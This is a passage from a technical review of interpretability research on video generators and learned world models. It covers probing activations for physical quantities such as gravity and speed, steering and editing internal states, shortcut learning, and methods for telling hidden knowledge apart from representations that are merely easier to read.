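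*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski et al., 2026) applied the first method to three open generators: Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). All three generate video from a starting image. The researchers rendered 200 videos in a physics simulator for each of three scenarios, in which a ball rolls across a floor, two balls collide, or a ball flies through the air. In the flight videos, gravity varied between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², about a fiftieth of the Earth's, so that the ball never landed. The probe could not have recovered these values from a network that represented normal Earth gravity in every video.

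The networks received an empty prompt and a first frame without noise. The researchers recorded activations at six noise levels, from τ = 0.99 to τ = 0.14, and fitted linear probes to them. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the networks' input, which was the noisy compressed video and the first frame.

At the highest noise level, probes on the input did no better than chance, while probes on the activations accurately predicted the rolling ball's speed and direction. As the noise fell, the input probes became as accurate for these two quantities. But even at the lowest noise level, R² for gravity and launch angle was 0.40 to 0.69 higher from the activations than from the input in all three models. The angle at which two balls approach each other was harder to recover. R² for this angle was higher from the activations than from the input by 0.47 in Wan and 0.30 in CogVideoX,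 but in Open-Sora the probe couldn't recover the angle at all.

These scores depend on which tokens are averaged. The researchers averaged the activations only over the tokens in a small disc around the ball, which make up 1% to 2% of the total. The table compares this with averaging over the whole video, at a noise level of one half. Each cell gives the R² from all tokens, then from the tokens in the disc.

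| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.74 / 0.98 | 0.64 / 0.91 |
| Launch angle | 0.61 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.92 | 0.71 / 0.83 |
| Gravity | 0.13 / 0.92 | 0.23 / 0.90 | 0.17 / 0.61 |

An engineer who averaged over the whole frame would have concluded that these networks hardly represent gravity. To study a grasp, the engineer should read the tokens on the mug and the fingertips, and there may be very few of them. The positions of the mug and fingertips are known in simulated videos, but someone has to track them in real recordings.

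Two controls make it unlikely that the probes succeeded by accident. When the researchers shuffled the labels between videos, the average R² was −0.056, so the probes don't find patterns where there are none. The researchers also moved the disc away from the ball. A disc that followed a mirror image of the ball's path kept some information about direction, presumably because its own movement revealed the path, but much less than the disc on the ball. A disc that stayed at the mirrored starting point kept even less.

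The networks also combine information across time. Probes could read gravity from the tokens on the ball at a single moment with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 from the noise-free compressed video at the same moment. Gravity only shows in how a ball's speed changes, so the network must have compared several moments and stored the result in the ball's tokens. In the collision videos, tokens from before the impact also contained information about the speed after it. That information could have come from the later frames, since they were part of the input and attention covers the whole clip, so it is not evidence of prediction.

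Kneifl and colleagues then applied the probes to new scenes, with a different floor, a can instead of a ball, a different camera angle, or five balls instead of two. Without adjustment, the probes mostly failed, with a median R² of 0.16. Their readings still rose and fell with the true values (the median correlation was 0.90) but had the wrong scale and offset. After the researchers corrected both using ten videos of the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora, where probes had reached 0.84 in the original scenes. A probe fitted to simulated grasps will probably need a similar correction on real ones, and a high score in simulation doesn't guarantee that the correction will be enough.

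### Making a ball roll the other way

Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the networks use the information that the probes read by trying to reverse a rolling ball. They took 52 blocks of starting noise from which the generators made a ball roll left. During the first quarter of generation, they pushed one layer's activations towards the probe's pattern for rightward motion. They then used an object tracker to determine which way the ball went in the finished video. This test is much stronger than Alam's steering experiment on VideoMAE, which used the same probe both to supply the steering direction and to measure the effect.

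| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards rightward motion: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asking for rightward motion: ball rolls right | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| Opposite push: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opposite push: ball still clearly rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The first three rows show that the pattern affects the generated motion and that its sign matters. In the last row, the opposite push should have changed nothing because the ball was already rolling left, but the tracker could no longer identify a clear direction in a quarter to two thirds of the videos. Pushes of this strength evidently disrupt many videos.

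It is also unclear what the pattern represents. It contains a separate vector for every token position in the clip. A ball that rolls right ends up on the right of the frame, so the pattern may specify where the ball should appear at each moment rather than a general direction. When the researchers averaged the pattern into a single vector and applied it everywhere, it had no effect at low strength, and increasing the strength ruined the video without reversing the ball's direction. They haven't yet found how to steer other quantities, such as speed or gravity. Engineers can't use these probes as controls for adjusting a simulated scene.

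### Plausibility in generators and encoders

Esmati and colleagues probed for physical plausibility rather than measured quantities. They took possible and impossible videos from IntPhys and InfLevel and ran the samplers of three small generators (WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B) backwards on them. They then fitted a linear probe to each layer at the halfway point of the reversed run to classify videos as possible or impossible. Averaged across layers and both benchmarks, the probes on WAN-1.3B classified 81.3% of single videos correctly, compared with 71.4% for those on V-JEPA 2 Large, an encoder designed to produce useful features. All three generators beat all four encoders in the comparison.

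Averaging over layers may account for some of this gap. In V-JEPA 2, the first third of the layers contains almost no readable plausibility signal, which lowers the average. Someone choosing an encoder would use its best layer instead. On the harder *IntPhys 2*, the generators' advantage disappeared, and both generators and encoders scored between about 55% and 68%.

Punzo and colleagues included a larger generator, LTX-Video with 13 billion parameters, in their comparison, and its rank depended on the probe. With linear probes it came first on MVP, with 50.2% of pairs correct, and second on *IntPhys 2*, with 49.7% of scenes. With attentive probes it came last on both, scoring 83.0% on MVP, where the encoders scored at least 89.9%, and 48.4% on *IntPhys 2*, where they scored at least 58.8%. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because generators do well when the probe is a weighted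 sum of averaged activations, and encoders do better when the probe can use the order and position of the tokens.

A high plausibility score is also a poor guide to whether a network represents exact quantities. Esmati and colleagues fitted probes using videos of a thrown ball from Kang and colleagues' simulated scenes. The probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly in all three generators. For starting velocity, R² was 0.88 in WAN-1.3B, which had the best plausibility score, and at least 0.99 in the other two.

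### Corrupting one layer at a time

Esmati and colleagues also tested which layers affect the physics of a generated video. They generated a video from the noise recovered from a possible scene, then generated it again from the same noise while disturbing the output h of one layer at every step:

h̃ = h + α · σ(h) · ε

Here ε is random noise, σ(h) is how widely a token's activations vary, and α is the strength of the disturbance, which they set to 0.5. They ran the sampler backwards on the new video and used the plausibility probes to measure how much less plausible it had become. They repeated this for every layer, using 180 scenes for WAN-1.3B.

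In that model, disturbing layers 3 to 5 did the most damage, but probes for plausibility worked best at layer 22 of 30. CogVideoX-2B was also most sensitive in its early layers, and LTX-2B in its early and late layers. The layer where a probe scores highest is evidently not the best one to edit when trying to change plausibility.

The test can't show that the early layers are responsible for physics in particular. A disturbance in layer 3 passes through all the later layers and can degrade the picture in many ways. The probes used to score the resulting videos were fitted to undamaged ones, so they may give any damaged video a low plausibility score. To test for an effect specific to physics, researchers could check whether disturbing a layer changes the physics more than it changes sharpness or colour.

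### Discarding implausible videos early

If a video generator's activations reveal partway through generation that a video will break the laws of physics, generation can be stopped early. Tang, Zhong and Ding tested this idea in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026). They added noise to about 4,500 videos that people had rated for physical common sense, then passed them through CogVideoX-2B. Linear probes on the model's activations reached an AUC of up to 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the noisy compressed video at the same noise level.

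The videos came from seven generators with recognisable styles, and some generators tend to do badly, so a probe could score well just by identifying the generator. The researchers therefore fitted separate probes to each generator's videos. These probes had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.71, so some of the signal remained, though very little at the low end. Probes fitted to one generator's videos averaged only 0.54 on another's. General video quality explained little, since a standard quality score predicted the ratings with an AUC of only 0.56.

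Tang and colleagues then trained a small network on the activations to rate unfinished videos. They started four videos from the same prompt, dropped the two lowest-rated after 20 of 50 steps, and dropped one more after 30. This takes 120 passes, compared with 200 for finishing all four. On CogVideoX-2B, it cut the time by 37%, from 778 to 490 seconds. Generating a single video without selection takes 204 seconds. The chosen videos scored 0.515 on the physics benchmark PhyGenBench, the same as finishing all four and picking the best-rated one.

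Using the physics ratings to choose which videos to discard raised the score by only 0.025, from 0.490 when videos were discarded at random. The published score for a single video from this generator is 0.370, and Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to generating several videos. That can't be right, because picking one of four videos at random gives the same average quality as generating one. A difference in set-up is more likely, since the published score comes from the benchmark's creators.

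On Wan 2.1, selection raised the score from 0.569 to 0.612, but much of that rise may also be luck, because the videos that were kept had almost the same ratings as the ones that were dropped. On CogVideoX-5B, selection made almost no difference (0.363 and 0.365).

Using the ratings to steer worked better on CogVideoX-5B. At several steps, the researchers calculated which small change to the unfinished video would raise its rating most, and made that change. Together with selection, this raised the benchmark score to 0.496. The benchmark doesn't use the ratings, so the improvement isn't circular. On Wan, however, steering brought no gain over selection alone.

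### Hidden knowledge or easier reading

Esmati and colleagues conclude in their subtitle that video diffusion models can "know more than they show". If that is true, a simulator might contain the correct outcome of a grasp while displaying the wrong one, and a probe could recover the correct one. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) looked for such hidden knowledge and found very little.

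The argument starts from the clean-sample estimate, the network's guess at the finished video. At every step, the network computes this estimate from its activations a and the noisy input x_τ. A calculation can't add information about an outcome y, so

I(y; x̂₀) ≤ I(y; a, x_τ)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The activations and the input together always contain at least as much as the estimate, so in this sense every diffusion model knows at least as much as it shows. What matters is whether the activations contain something useful that a good probe can't find in the estimate.

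A higher probe score on the activations than on the estimated frame doesn't show that the activations contain information the frame lacks. Suppose the estimated frame shows a fingertip at position p and the side of a mug at position q, while one activation equals the gap |p − q|. A linear probe can recover the gap perfectly from the activation but not from p and q, because an absolute value isn't a weighted sum. The probe therefore scores much better on the activations, even though the gap is also visible in the estimated frame.

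Ghorbani therefore measures what a layer adds to the estimate:

gain = R²(estimate + layer) − R²(estimate)

The two probes must be equally flexible and equally well tuned. If the probe could get everything it needs from the estimate without the layer, the gain is zero.

Most of the study concerns models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human body, not video generators. These models output joint positions, so Ghorbani can calculate the physics of any finished or estimated motion exactly. Ghorbani recorded two versions of MDM and one model called MotionDiffuse as they generated motions. Each produced 3,000 motions from 250 prompts and another 2,940 from prompts about jumping. The table shows one version of MDM a fifth of the way through generation. Balance means how far the body's centre of mass, shifted ahead according to its speed, lies inside or outside the area covered by the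 feet.

| Probe | Balance (R²) | Fall rate of jumps (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the estimate | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Linear, on the layer | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Tuned, on the estimate | 0.889 | 0.351 |
| Tuned, on the layer | 0.863 | 0.427 |
| Tuned, on both | 0.889 | 0.428 |

With the two linear probes, the layer appears to contain more about balance than the estimate does. With tuned probes, which could be small networks and also received physical quantities calculated from the estimate, the estimate does better and adding the layer gains nothing. Across all three models, adding a layer gained at most 0.01 for balance and for whether the body is in flight. To check that the method could detect a gain of this size, Ghorbani added an artificial signal worth 0.005 to the layer, and the measured gain for balance rose to 0.013.

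The fall rate of jumps is the exception. Adding the layer raised R² by 0.077, and by almost the same amount in the other version of MDM. Early in generation, the activations therefore contain information about how fast a body will fall that no probe found in the estimate. The gain dropped to about 0.04 after two fifths of the steps and to 0.02 or less after three fifths. In MotionDiffuse, the gain was only 0.025 and less stable. When Ghorbani refitted the probes twice with different splits of the data, it was 0.022 the first time and zero the second.

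The argument about the estimate applies to every diffusion model, but the near-zero gains may not generalize. The body-motion models have only eight layers and represent no objects, and the layers of a large video generator could contain more information that is missing from its estimate. Stronger probes might also find more in the layers. Ghorbani calls repeating the experiment on a video generator the natural next step.

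Even if a video generator does encode physical knowledge internally, a probe might not reveal a hallucinated success. A probe fitted to the outcomes of generated videos predicts what the video will show. If the network is about to generate a mug that rises untouched, the probe will correctly predict a rising mug. To detect the error, engineers would have to fit the probe to what happened when a real robot carried out the same actions.

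### What the compressed video already contains

Esmati and colleagues also argued that the transformer constructs the plausibility signal itself, because their linear probes scored 50% on the compressed video before the transformer had processed it. Ghorbani repeated this test with the autoencoder of Wan 2.1 and 360 IntPhys videos, comparing possible and impossible videos of the same scene. Accuracy was 52% when the compressed video was averaged over the whole clip, and 54% when the order of frames and a coarse 4 by 4 grid of positions were kept. Ghorbani then fitted a linear probe to the absolute change between consecutive compressed frames in each grid cell, and accuracy rose to 78%. With shuffled labels, a similar probe stayed below 57% in 95% of trials.

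Ignoring the sign of the change makes such a difference because a linear probe can't separate the matched possible and impossible videos of an IntPhys scene unless its input already combines the opening with the ending. The size of the change between them does combine them. If a patch of the image has the value 1 when it contains a ball and 0 when it doesn't, the size of the change is 0 in both possible videos and 1 in both impossible ones.

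A linear probe was therefore likely to score near 50%, whatever the compressed video contained. The example also suggests a limit to Ghorbani's measure. If a screen covers the patch while the ball disappears, the value changes from ball to screen and then from screen to floor. Neither change involves both the beginning and the end of the video, so the measure probably detects only events that happen at least partly in view.

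The transformer still seems to make information in the compressed video easier for a simple probe to read, which is a weaker claim than saying it creates knowledge its input lacks. When judging one video at a time, Ghorbani's probe on the compressed video was right in 62% of cases, well below the 81% that Esmati and colleagues report for WAN-1.3B, although their figure also includes InfLevel.

Kneifl and colleagues' conclusion that the networks "add information beyond their input" needs the same correction. Their input probe averaged the compressed video over time, inside a disc that followed the ball, and so discarded most of the information about where the ball was. But gravity is contained in the ball's path. With heights y₁, y₂ and y₃ at equal intervals Δt,

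g = (2y₂ − y₁ − y₃) / Δt²

A probe that received these heights could calculate gravity from the noise-free video without the transformer. The advantage of 0.40 to 0.69 shows that the network has done most of this calculation and stored the result at the ball. This helps an engineer who wants to read the quantity, but it doesn't mean that the network contains information that its videos don't show.

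### Five checks for a probe result

Suppose an engineer records a world model while it generates grasps. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe on layer 20 predicts whether the mug in the finished video will rise, with an AUC of 0.90. A linear probe on the clean-sample estimate reaches only 0.80. Ghorbani recommends five checks before anyone concludes that the layer contains hidden knowledge. Applied to this result, they are:

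1. Read the estimate as carefully as the layer. The engineer should tune the same types of probe on the estimate alone and on the estimate with the layer, and repeat this for every layer. The combined probe should be allowed to ignore the layer, so that extra inputs can't lower its score. If both versions reach 0.91, the layer adds nothing. Planting a weak artificial signal in the layer shows whether the test could have detected a small gain. An AUC close to 1 can hide one.

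2. Compare rollouts of the same scene, and vary the amount of training data. If the mug nearly always rises from one starting frame and nearly never from another, a probe can reach 0.90 by recognising the frame. Rollouts with the same frame and actions but different starting noise rule this out. The engineer should also refit the probes on a half and a quarter of the data, because small samples can reverse a comparison. In Ghorbani's pilot study, with 52 training prompts, balance calculated directly from the estimate beat the linear probe on the layer. With about 200 prompts, the probe won.

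3. Try simple calculations on the input before concluding that it lacks the information. For a grasp, these could include the distance between finger and mug, or the size of the change from frame to frame near the fingertips.

4. Find out what makes the outcomes differ. If the hand never reaches the mug in most of the failed rollouts, an AUC of 0.90 mainly shows that the probe can tell whether the hand arrives. The engineer should calculate a separate score for rollouts in which the fingers touch the mug, where success depends on the grip.

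5. If the purpose is to stop bad rollouts early, compare the probe with a simple check of the decoded estimate, and work out how much a perfect detector would save. Suppose a fraction p of rollouts fail, the engineer replaces each failure once, and the detector acts after a fraction c of the steps. Finishing every rollout before checking it costs 1 + p rollouts on average, and a perfect detector saves (1 − c)p of that. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the saving is 0.08/1.1, or about 7%. In Ghorbani's own test, which looked for bodies that hover above the ground, stopping whenever the estimate already showed hovering saved 3% to 10% of the computation, about as much as a trained probe on the layers.

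## Editing the internal state to expose shortcuts

Even if a probe passes all five checks, the network may not use the quantity the probe reads. Editing the state is a stricter test. An engineer moves an object in a conventional simulator, where every position is known, and makes the corresponding change in the world model's activations. If the model's next prediction matches the simulator's next frame, the object's position is editable in that model.

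Editing the internal state is a stricter test than probing because the later layers have to compute the right consequences from the edited activations. It can also expose shortcuts. If a model uses only the width of the gripper's opening to predict that a mug will rise, an edit that moves the mug away from the fingers will not change the predicted lift.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) run the most thorough version of the test in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, comparing the model's whole next prediction with the correct one. Earlier, Joseph and colleagues had checked their edits to an encoder with a second probe, and Kneifl and colleagues had checked which way a generated ball rolled.

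### One edit in numbers

Suppose a mug is 2 cm above the table and rises 1 cm per frame. One layer of an invented world model has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and in ordinary clips both equal the mug's height. z₁ is a precise copy that later layers ignore. z₂ is slightly noisy, and later layers draw the mug in the next frame at height z₂ + 1. A linear probe gives more weight to the precise copy, say

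ŷ = 0.8 z₁ + 0.2 z₂

The engineer now lifts the mug to 6 cm in the simulator, so the next frame should show it at 7 cm instead of 3 cm. Brodjian and colleagues compare three methods, called editors, for making the matching change in the activations z, given the new simulator state s\*.

Pseudoinverse injection uses a linear probe f(z) = Wz + b:

z\* = z + α W⁺ (s\* − f(z))

W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, turns a desired change in the probe's reading into the smallest change in the activations that produces it. The step size α scales the edit, and α = 1 gives exactly the target reading. In the example, W⁺ = (0.8, 0.2) / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about (1.18, 0.29), and the reading has to rise by 4. The edit moves z₁ from 2 to 6.71 and z₂ from 2 to 3.18. The probe now reads 6, but the next frame shows the mug at only 4.18 cm. Setting α to 3.4 would bring z₂ to 6, but it would also push z₁ to 18, and such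 an extreme value would affect the prediction in most real networks.

Gradient steering uses a probe with a hidden layer. It takes 100 small steps that reduce the probe's error L:

z ← z − η ∇L(f(z), s\*)

Here η is the step size. The editor repeats the procedure at every later layer. Because the editor also follows a probe, it would mostly change z₁ in the example.

The inverse map works in the other direction. It is a small network g, trained to predict the activations from the simulator's state, and its output replaces the activations at one layer:

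z\* = g(s\*)

A height of 6 normally goes with activations of about (6, 6), so the inverse map writes those values and the mug appears at 7 cm. None of the three editors has access to the frames its edits should produce.

The score d_edit measures how far the prediction is from the correct frame after the edit, and d_uned measures how far it is from the frame that would have followed without the edit. Both scores cover only the parts of the output that the edit should change.

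Edit Index = (d_uned − d_edit) / (d_uned + d_edit)

The index runs from −1, when the edit has no effect, to +1, when it works perfectly. Edit Fidelity covers the whole output. It is 1 minus the ratio of the error after the edit to the error without the edit, so 0 means no improvement. For pseudoinverse injection in the example, the index is (1.18 − 2.82)/4 = −0.41 and the fidelity is 1 − 2.82/4 = 0.29. The inverse map scores 1 on both. Brodjian and colleagues count an editor as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25.

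### Othello and Rayworld

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing tokens on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. The model receives only the list of moves so far and predicts the next one. Because a computer picked every training move at random from the legal ones, the ideal prediction gives each legal move the same probability. An edit changes the colour of one token after 20 moves. The researchers also simplified the rules in two ways. In one, players may place a token next to any token of their own colour. In the other, tokens never change colour.

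Rayworld is closer to video. Two discs move in straight lines at constant speed, and an observer sees them through a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns one brightness value, so a frame is a single row of pixels. The only cues to distance are how many rays a disc covers and which disc hides the other. The simulator's state consists of the discs' positions and velocities, and an edit teleports one disc. In one variant, discs disappear for up to 12 frames. Other variants use fewer rays and larger discs.

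The researchers trained the same transformer, with eight blocks and about 25 million parameters, on every variant, changing only the input and output layers between the two environments. Each model closed at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the past and the best possible prediction, so weak prediction can't explain a failed edit. Each editor's cell in the table gives the index, then the fidelity.

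| Environment | Linear probe score | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, normal rules | 0.975 | +0.82 / 0.70 | +0.83 / 0.72 | +0.81 / 0.62 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.947 | +0.35 / 0.17 | −0.06 / 0.21 | +0.66 / 0.49 |
| Othello, simpler placement, fixed colours | 0.988 | −0.23 / 0.19 | −0.96 / −0.01 | −0.03 / 0.26 |
| Othello, fixed colours | 1.000 | −0.95 / 0.00 | −0.97 / −0.01 | −0.93 / −0.01 |
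| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 / 0.04 | −0.16 / 0.04 | +0.59 / 0.66 |
| Rayworld, disappearing discs | 0.907 | +0.02 / 0.01 | −0.09 / 0.02 | +0.51 / 0.55 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | +0.14 / 0.15 | −0.10 / 0.14 | +0.81 / 0.77 |

In Othello, all three editors work under the normal rules, but each simplification of the rules makes editing harder. If colours are fixed and the other rules stay the same, every game fills the same chequerboard, so a token's colour depends only on its square. A probe can then read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but no edit works. The games contain no examples of what follows when a token has the other colour, so the model can fit them without representing colour separately from the square.

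An edit can also fail because of a flaw in the editor. With both simplifications, the inverse map failed when the researchers fitted it to all moves of the game, but its index reached +0.86 when they fitted it only to positions after 20 moves. That map also worked after nearby even-numbered moves but failed after every odd-numbered one, when it was the other player's turn.

In Rayworld, the probes read the discs' positions well, but neither editor that relies on them succeeded. At α = 1, pseudoinverse injection moves the probe's reading to the target but hardly changes the predicted frame, as in the mug example. Larger steps, up to α = 175, didn't help. Training also raised the probe scores only slightly. With 128 rays, a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.973 on the trained network and 0.945 on an untrained one.

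Steering improved when the probes predicted which rays each disc lights instead of its exact position. In the five-ray version, the index rose to +0.51 for pseudoinverse injection and +0.60 for gradient steering. Dividing the scene into evenly spaced cells also helped, but less. This suggests that the network's state is organised around the image rather than a map of the scene.

### A board in one network, a picture in the other

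To find out how each network computes its prediction, Brodjian and colleagues edited its internal state after every block. In Othello, the inverse map works only after blocks 4 and 5. Preventing the last two blocks from attending to earlier moves barely affects the predictions, but doing so from block 5 onwards clearly harms them. The network apparently compresses the move history into a board by the middle blocks, then computes the legal moves from that board.

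The Rayworld network has no such stage. When the researchers passed the activations after each block straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after block 3 and most of the frame's detail after block 5. The network seems to shift the recent frames along and gradually refine the picture, without forming a single record of where the discs are. This is a shortcut because it predicts well without tracking the disc positions that cause the image.

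The inverse map still works because it turns the new positions into an approximation of this half-finished picture. It explains only 34% of the variation in the activations at the layer where it edits best, but evidently this includes much of what the later layers use. This shows that an engineer can control the network using a simulator's state, but it doesn't show that the network contains one.

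Several controls support this reading. Averaging the activations of the ten most similar training examples gave an index of only +0.33, so the inverse map does more than recall training examples. Replacing the last input frame with a picture of the edited scene also failed, and matching the inverse map took three replaced frames. The researchers also ran the network on a complete history of the edited scene and copied its activations into the original run. This raised the index to +0.91, so a nearly perfect edit exists and the editors fall short of it.

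### What a model has to remember

To explain these differences, Brodjian and colleagues use an idea from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction. A causal state is a group of histories that all lead to the same predictions. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future frames | x, u) = P(future frames | x′, u) for every u

where u stands for future inputs chosen from outside, such as camera positions or a robot's actions. A model that knows the causal state has all it needs to predict as well as possible.

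Suppose a camera records someone filling one of two empty mugs. If nothing in the training data ever reveals what is inside a mug, the future frames are the same whichever mug was filled, so the two possible histories share a causal state. Storing which mug is full then doesn't improve the model's predictions. If the robot may tip a mug over, the futures differ, and the model has to store which mug is full to predict them well.

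Under one proposed definition, a shortcut exists when the causal state is coarser than the simulator's state, so a model can predict optimally without the full state. Keeping the missing details would then not improve even a larger model's predictions, but it could if the model had to predict something different.

They tested this by rendering each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The network had to process the current frame before it received the next viewpoint, and could then use only the resulting activations to draw the next frame. Those activations therefore had to support drawing the scene from any viewpoint. With eight rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering, so both editors now succeeded. With 128 rays, the index reached only +0.20 for pseudoinverse injection and +0.14 for gradient steering.

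The gain disappeared when the network could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, because it no longer had to prepare for every possible viewpoint. Showing five fixed viewpoints in every frame didn't help either, so the gain came from uncertainty about the next viewpoint rather than from the extra information.

A robot's future actions are also inputs that a model can't know in advance, so training on varied actions might have a similar effect. Brodjian and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. *AnyGoal* (2026) offers some indirect support. It measured how much a model's predicted features changed when researchers replaced the recorded action with another. Models trained on expert demonstrations responded less when the expert's goal largely determined the action, such as when carrying a peg towards its hole. This would be expected if the model partly predicts the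 expert's habits, though a weak response isn't necessarily wrong.

### Edits in learned game simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS divides each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. In Pong, R² was at least 0.95 for both simulators.

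Zhang then shifted the activations in one IRIS layer along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of 0.96 or more. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses the information. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study measured how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved to the right place. Larger shifts in almost any direction would also change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

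In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did check whether edits made predictions more accurate. They tested DIAMOND and two other learned simulators, DreamerV3 and STORM, on three tasks each. After the model had made four predictions on its own, they corrected its activations once and tracked accuracy over the next eight frames. Copying in the activations computed from the real image improved those later frames in all nine combinations of simulator and task, by 0.9 to 10.8 points out of 100. Ten editors that worked without the real image did much worse, beating copying in only one case. An editor similar to pseudoinverse injection changed the accuracy of the edited frame by −0.3 to +2.2 points.

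These editors had only 15 to 36 training examples per task, compared with about 1.2 million for the main Othello and Rayworld probes. They may therefore have failed because they had too little data rather than because the networks lack usable directions.

The benefit of an edit can also fade during a rollout, as the gain from copying did in five of the nine combinations. The Rayworld transformer loses an edit almost at once, because its next step takes the original frames as input again. In a test with 32 edits, the index fell from +0.61 to −0.63 after one frame. Brodjian and colleagues made edits last by using the inverse map to regenerate the earlier frames to match the new scene. This requires running the physics backwards, which is easy for discs in uniform motion but not for a mug that has just slipped.

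### Colour as a shortcut for speed

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, planted a shortcut in a 488-million-parameter video generator by training it on clips in which red masses on a spring always oscillated slowly and blue ones quickly. They then showed it red masses oscillating quickly. With only eight frames of motion visible, three separately trained copies of the model each continued 8 to 16 of 32 such clips at the slow speed.

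The team next took clips in which colour had misled the model and reran each with the mass in its usual colour for that speed. Adding the difference between the two sets of activations to the original run restored roughly the right speed in 92% of new cases. A formula that used only the desired speed and the mass's position and velocity in the last observed frame worked in 86%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the correct motion but failed to use it. Part of this result has a simpler explanation. The two runs differed only in colour, so the edit may mainly encode that the mass is blue. Edits towards fast motion also shifted the generated mass towards blue, which is consistent with this explanation.

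The shortcut also appeared when the researchers adapted a pretrained generator, Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, to the biased clips. The adapted model followed the observed motion in only 9% of the conflicting cases. When the researchers first trained it on grey masses, so colour could not be used to predict speed, and then on the same biased clips, it followed the motion in 80%. In both versions, edits worked in the earlier blocks but abruptly stopped working about halfway through the network. Engineers who edit only a late layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacks the information.

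### Attention heads behind a floating ball

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* looks for the source of errors that no one introduced deliberately. In its main example, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 generates a video from a text prompt about a basketball that should fall and bounce. In the first five of 50 denoising steps, the attention heads that connect the video to the word "basketball" narrow the ball's possible positions in each frame from several to one.

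The researchers switched off groups of these heads to see which ones mattered. Removing one small group made the ball's path collapse. Attention in another group also followed the ball, but removing that group only shifted the starting position slightly. A path that is visible in the activations may therefore play little part in producing the motion.

They trace the physical errors to the heads that connect the video's frames with one another. The network encodes positions in a way that makes each patch attend mostly to the same place in other frames. If the ball's position settles too high in one frame, the neighbouring frames tend to copy it, and the ball hangs in the air. For two matching patches Δp positions apart, one component of the attention score is proportional to

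cos(λ θ Δp)

where θ is a fixed frequency and λ is normally 1. With θ = 0.3 and Δp = 5, this equals 0.07. Lowering λ to 0.75 raises it to 0.43, so a more distant and perhaps more plausible position gets a better chance.

Lowering λ for height and width during the first five steps raised the share of videos that followed physical common sense on the VideoPhy benchmark from 29% to 40%, without retraining. Rewriting the prompts alone raised it to 44%, and doing both raised it to 59%. The improvement fits the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it, since weaker position encoding could help in other ways. The heads that attend to the prompt may also matter less in a robot simulator that receives numerical actions.

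### From toy worlds to large video models

The Othello and Rayworld scores are weak evidence about any particular video generator, because Brodjian and colleagues tested one small architecture and found that editability depends heavily on the environment. The causal-state argument applies to any model that learns by prediction. By that argument, a simulator trained on fixed cameras and repetitive demonstrations should be more likely to learn a shortcut than one trained on moving cameras and varied actions, but nobody has confirmed this in a large model.

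Tests that examine only outputs show that large models have a related weakness. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 video models pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just short of a table's tipping point or just past it. The best model showed the right outcome for both images in 18% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. When the prompt stated the outcome, the same model succeeded in 74% of pairs. The models can often generate the right outcome but fail to infer it from the image. This test can't show whether they fail to encode the detail that decides the outcome, such as the box's distance from the tipping point, or encode it but don't use it. Editing their internal state could help distinguish these two cases.

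A model with an editable state may still predict the effects of actions incorrectly. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) examined three copies of a model that predicts features for a simulated running robot. Probes could read the robot's speed from the activations, but the model's predictions of how different actions would change that speed were less accurate than assuming no change. Five copies of another model didn't fail this badly.

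An engineer can try the edit test on a robot simulator by rendering grasps in a conventional simulator, moving the mug a few centimetres away from the fingers, and editing each layer in turn. The best first edit is to copy in the activations from a full run of the changed scene. If the model still predicts a lift, either it mispredicts the changed scene or the edit comes too late in the network. If copying removes the predicted lift but the fitted editors do not, the layer can control the outcome and the problem is in the editors.

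## Testing what the model keeps of hidden objects

Robots often block the camera's view of the objects they work on. A hand closing around a mug hides the handle, and an arm reaching across a table may hide the spoon behind it. A simulator has to keep these objects in its predictions while they are out of view. A world model may follow a visible mug accurately and still fail at this, because a network can follow visible objects by matching patches that look alike in neighbouring frames. A hidden object has no matching patch, so the network has to carry its presence and position forward from earlier frames.

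### How a generator follows visible objects

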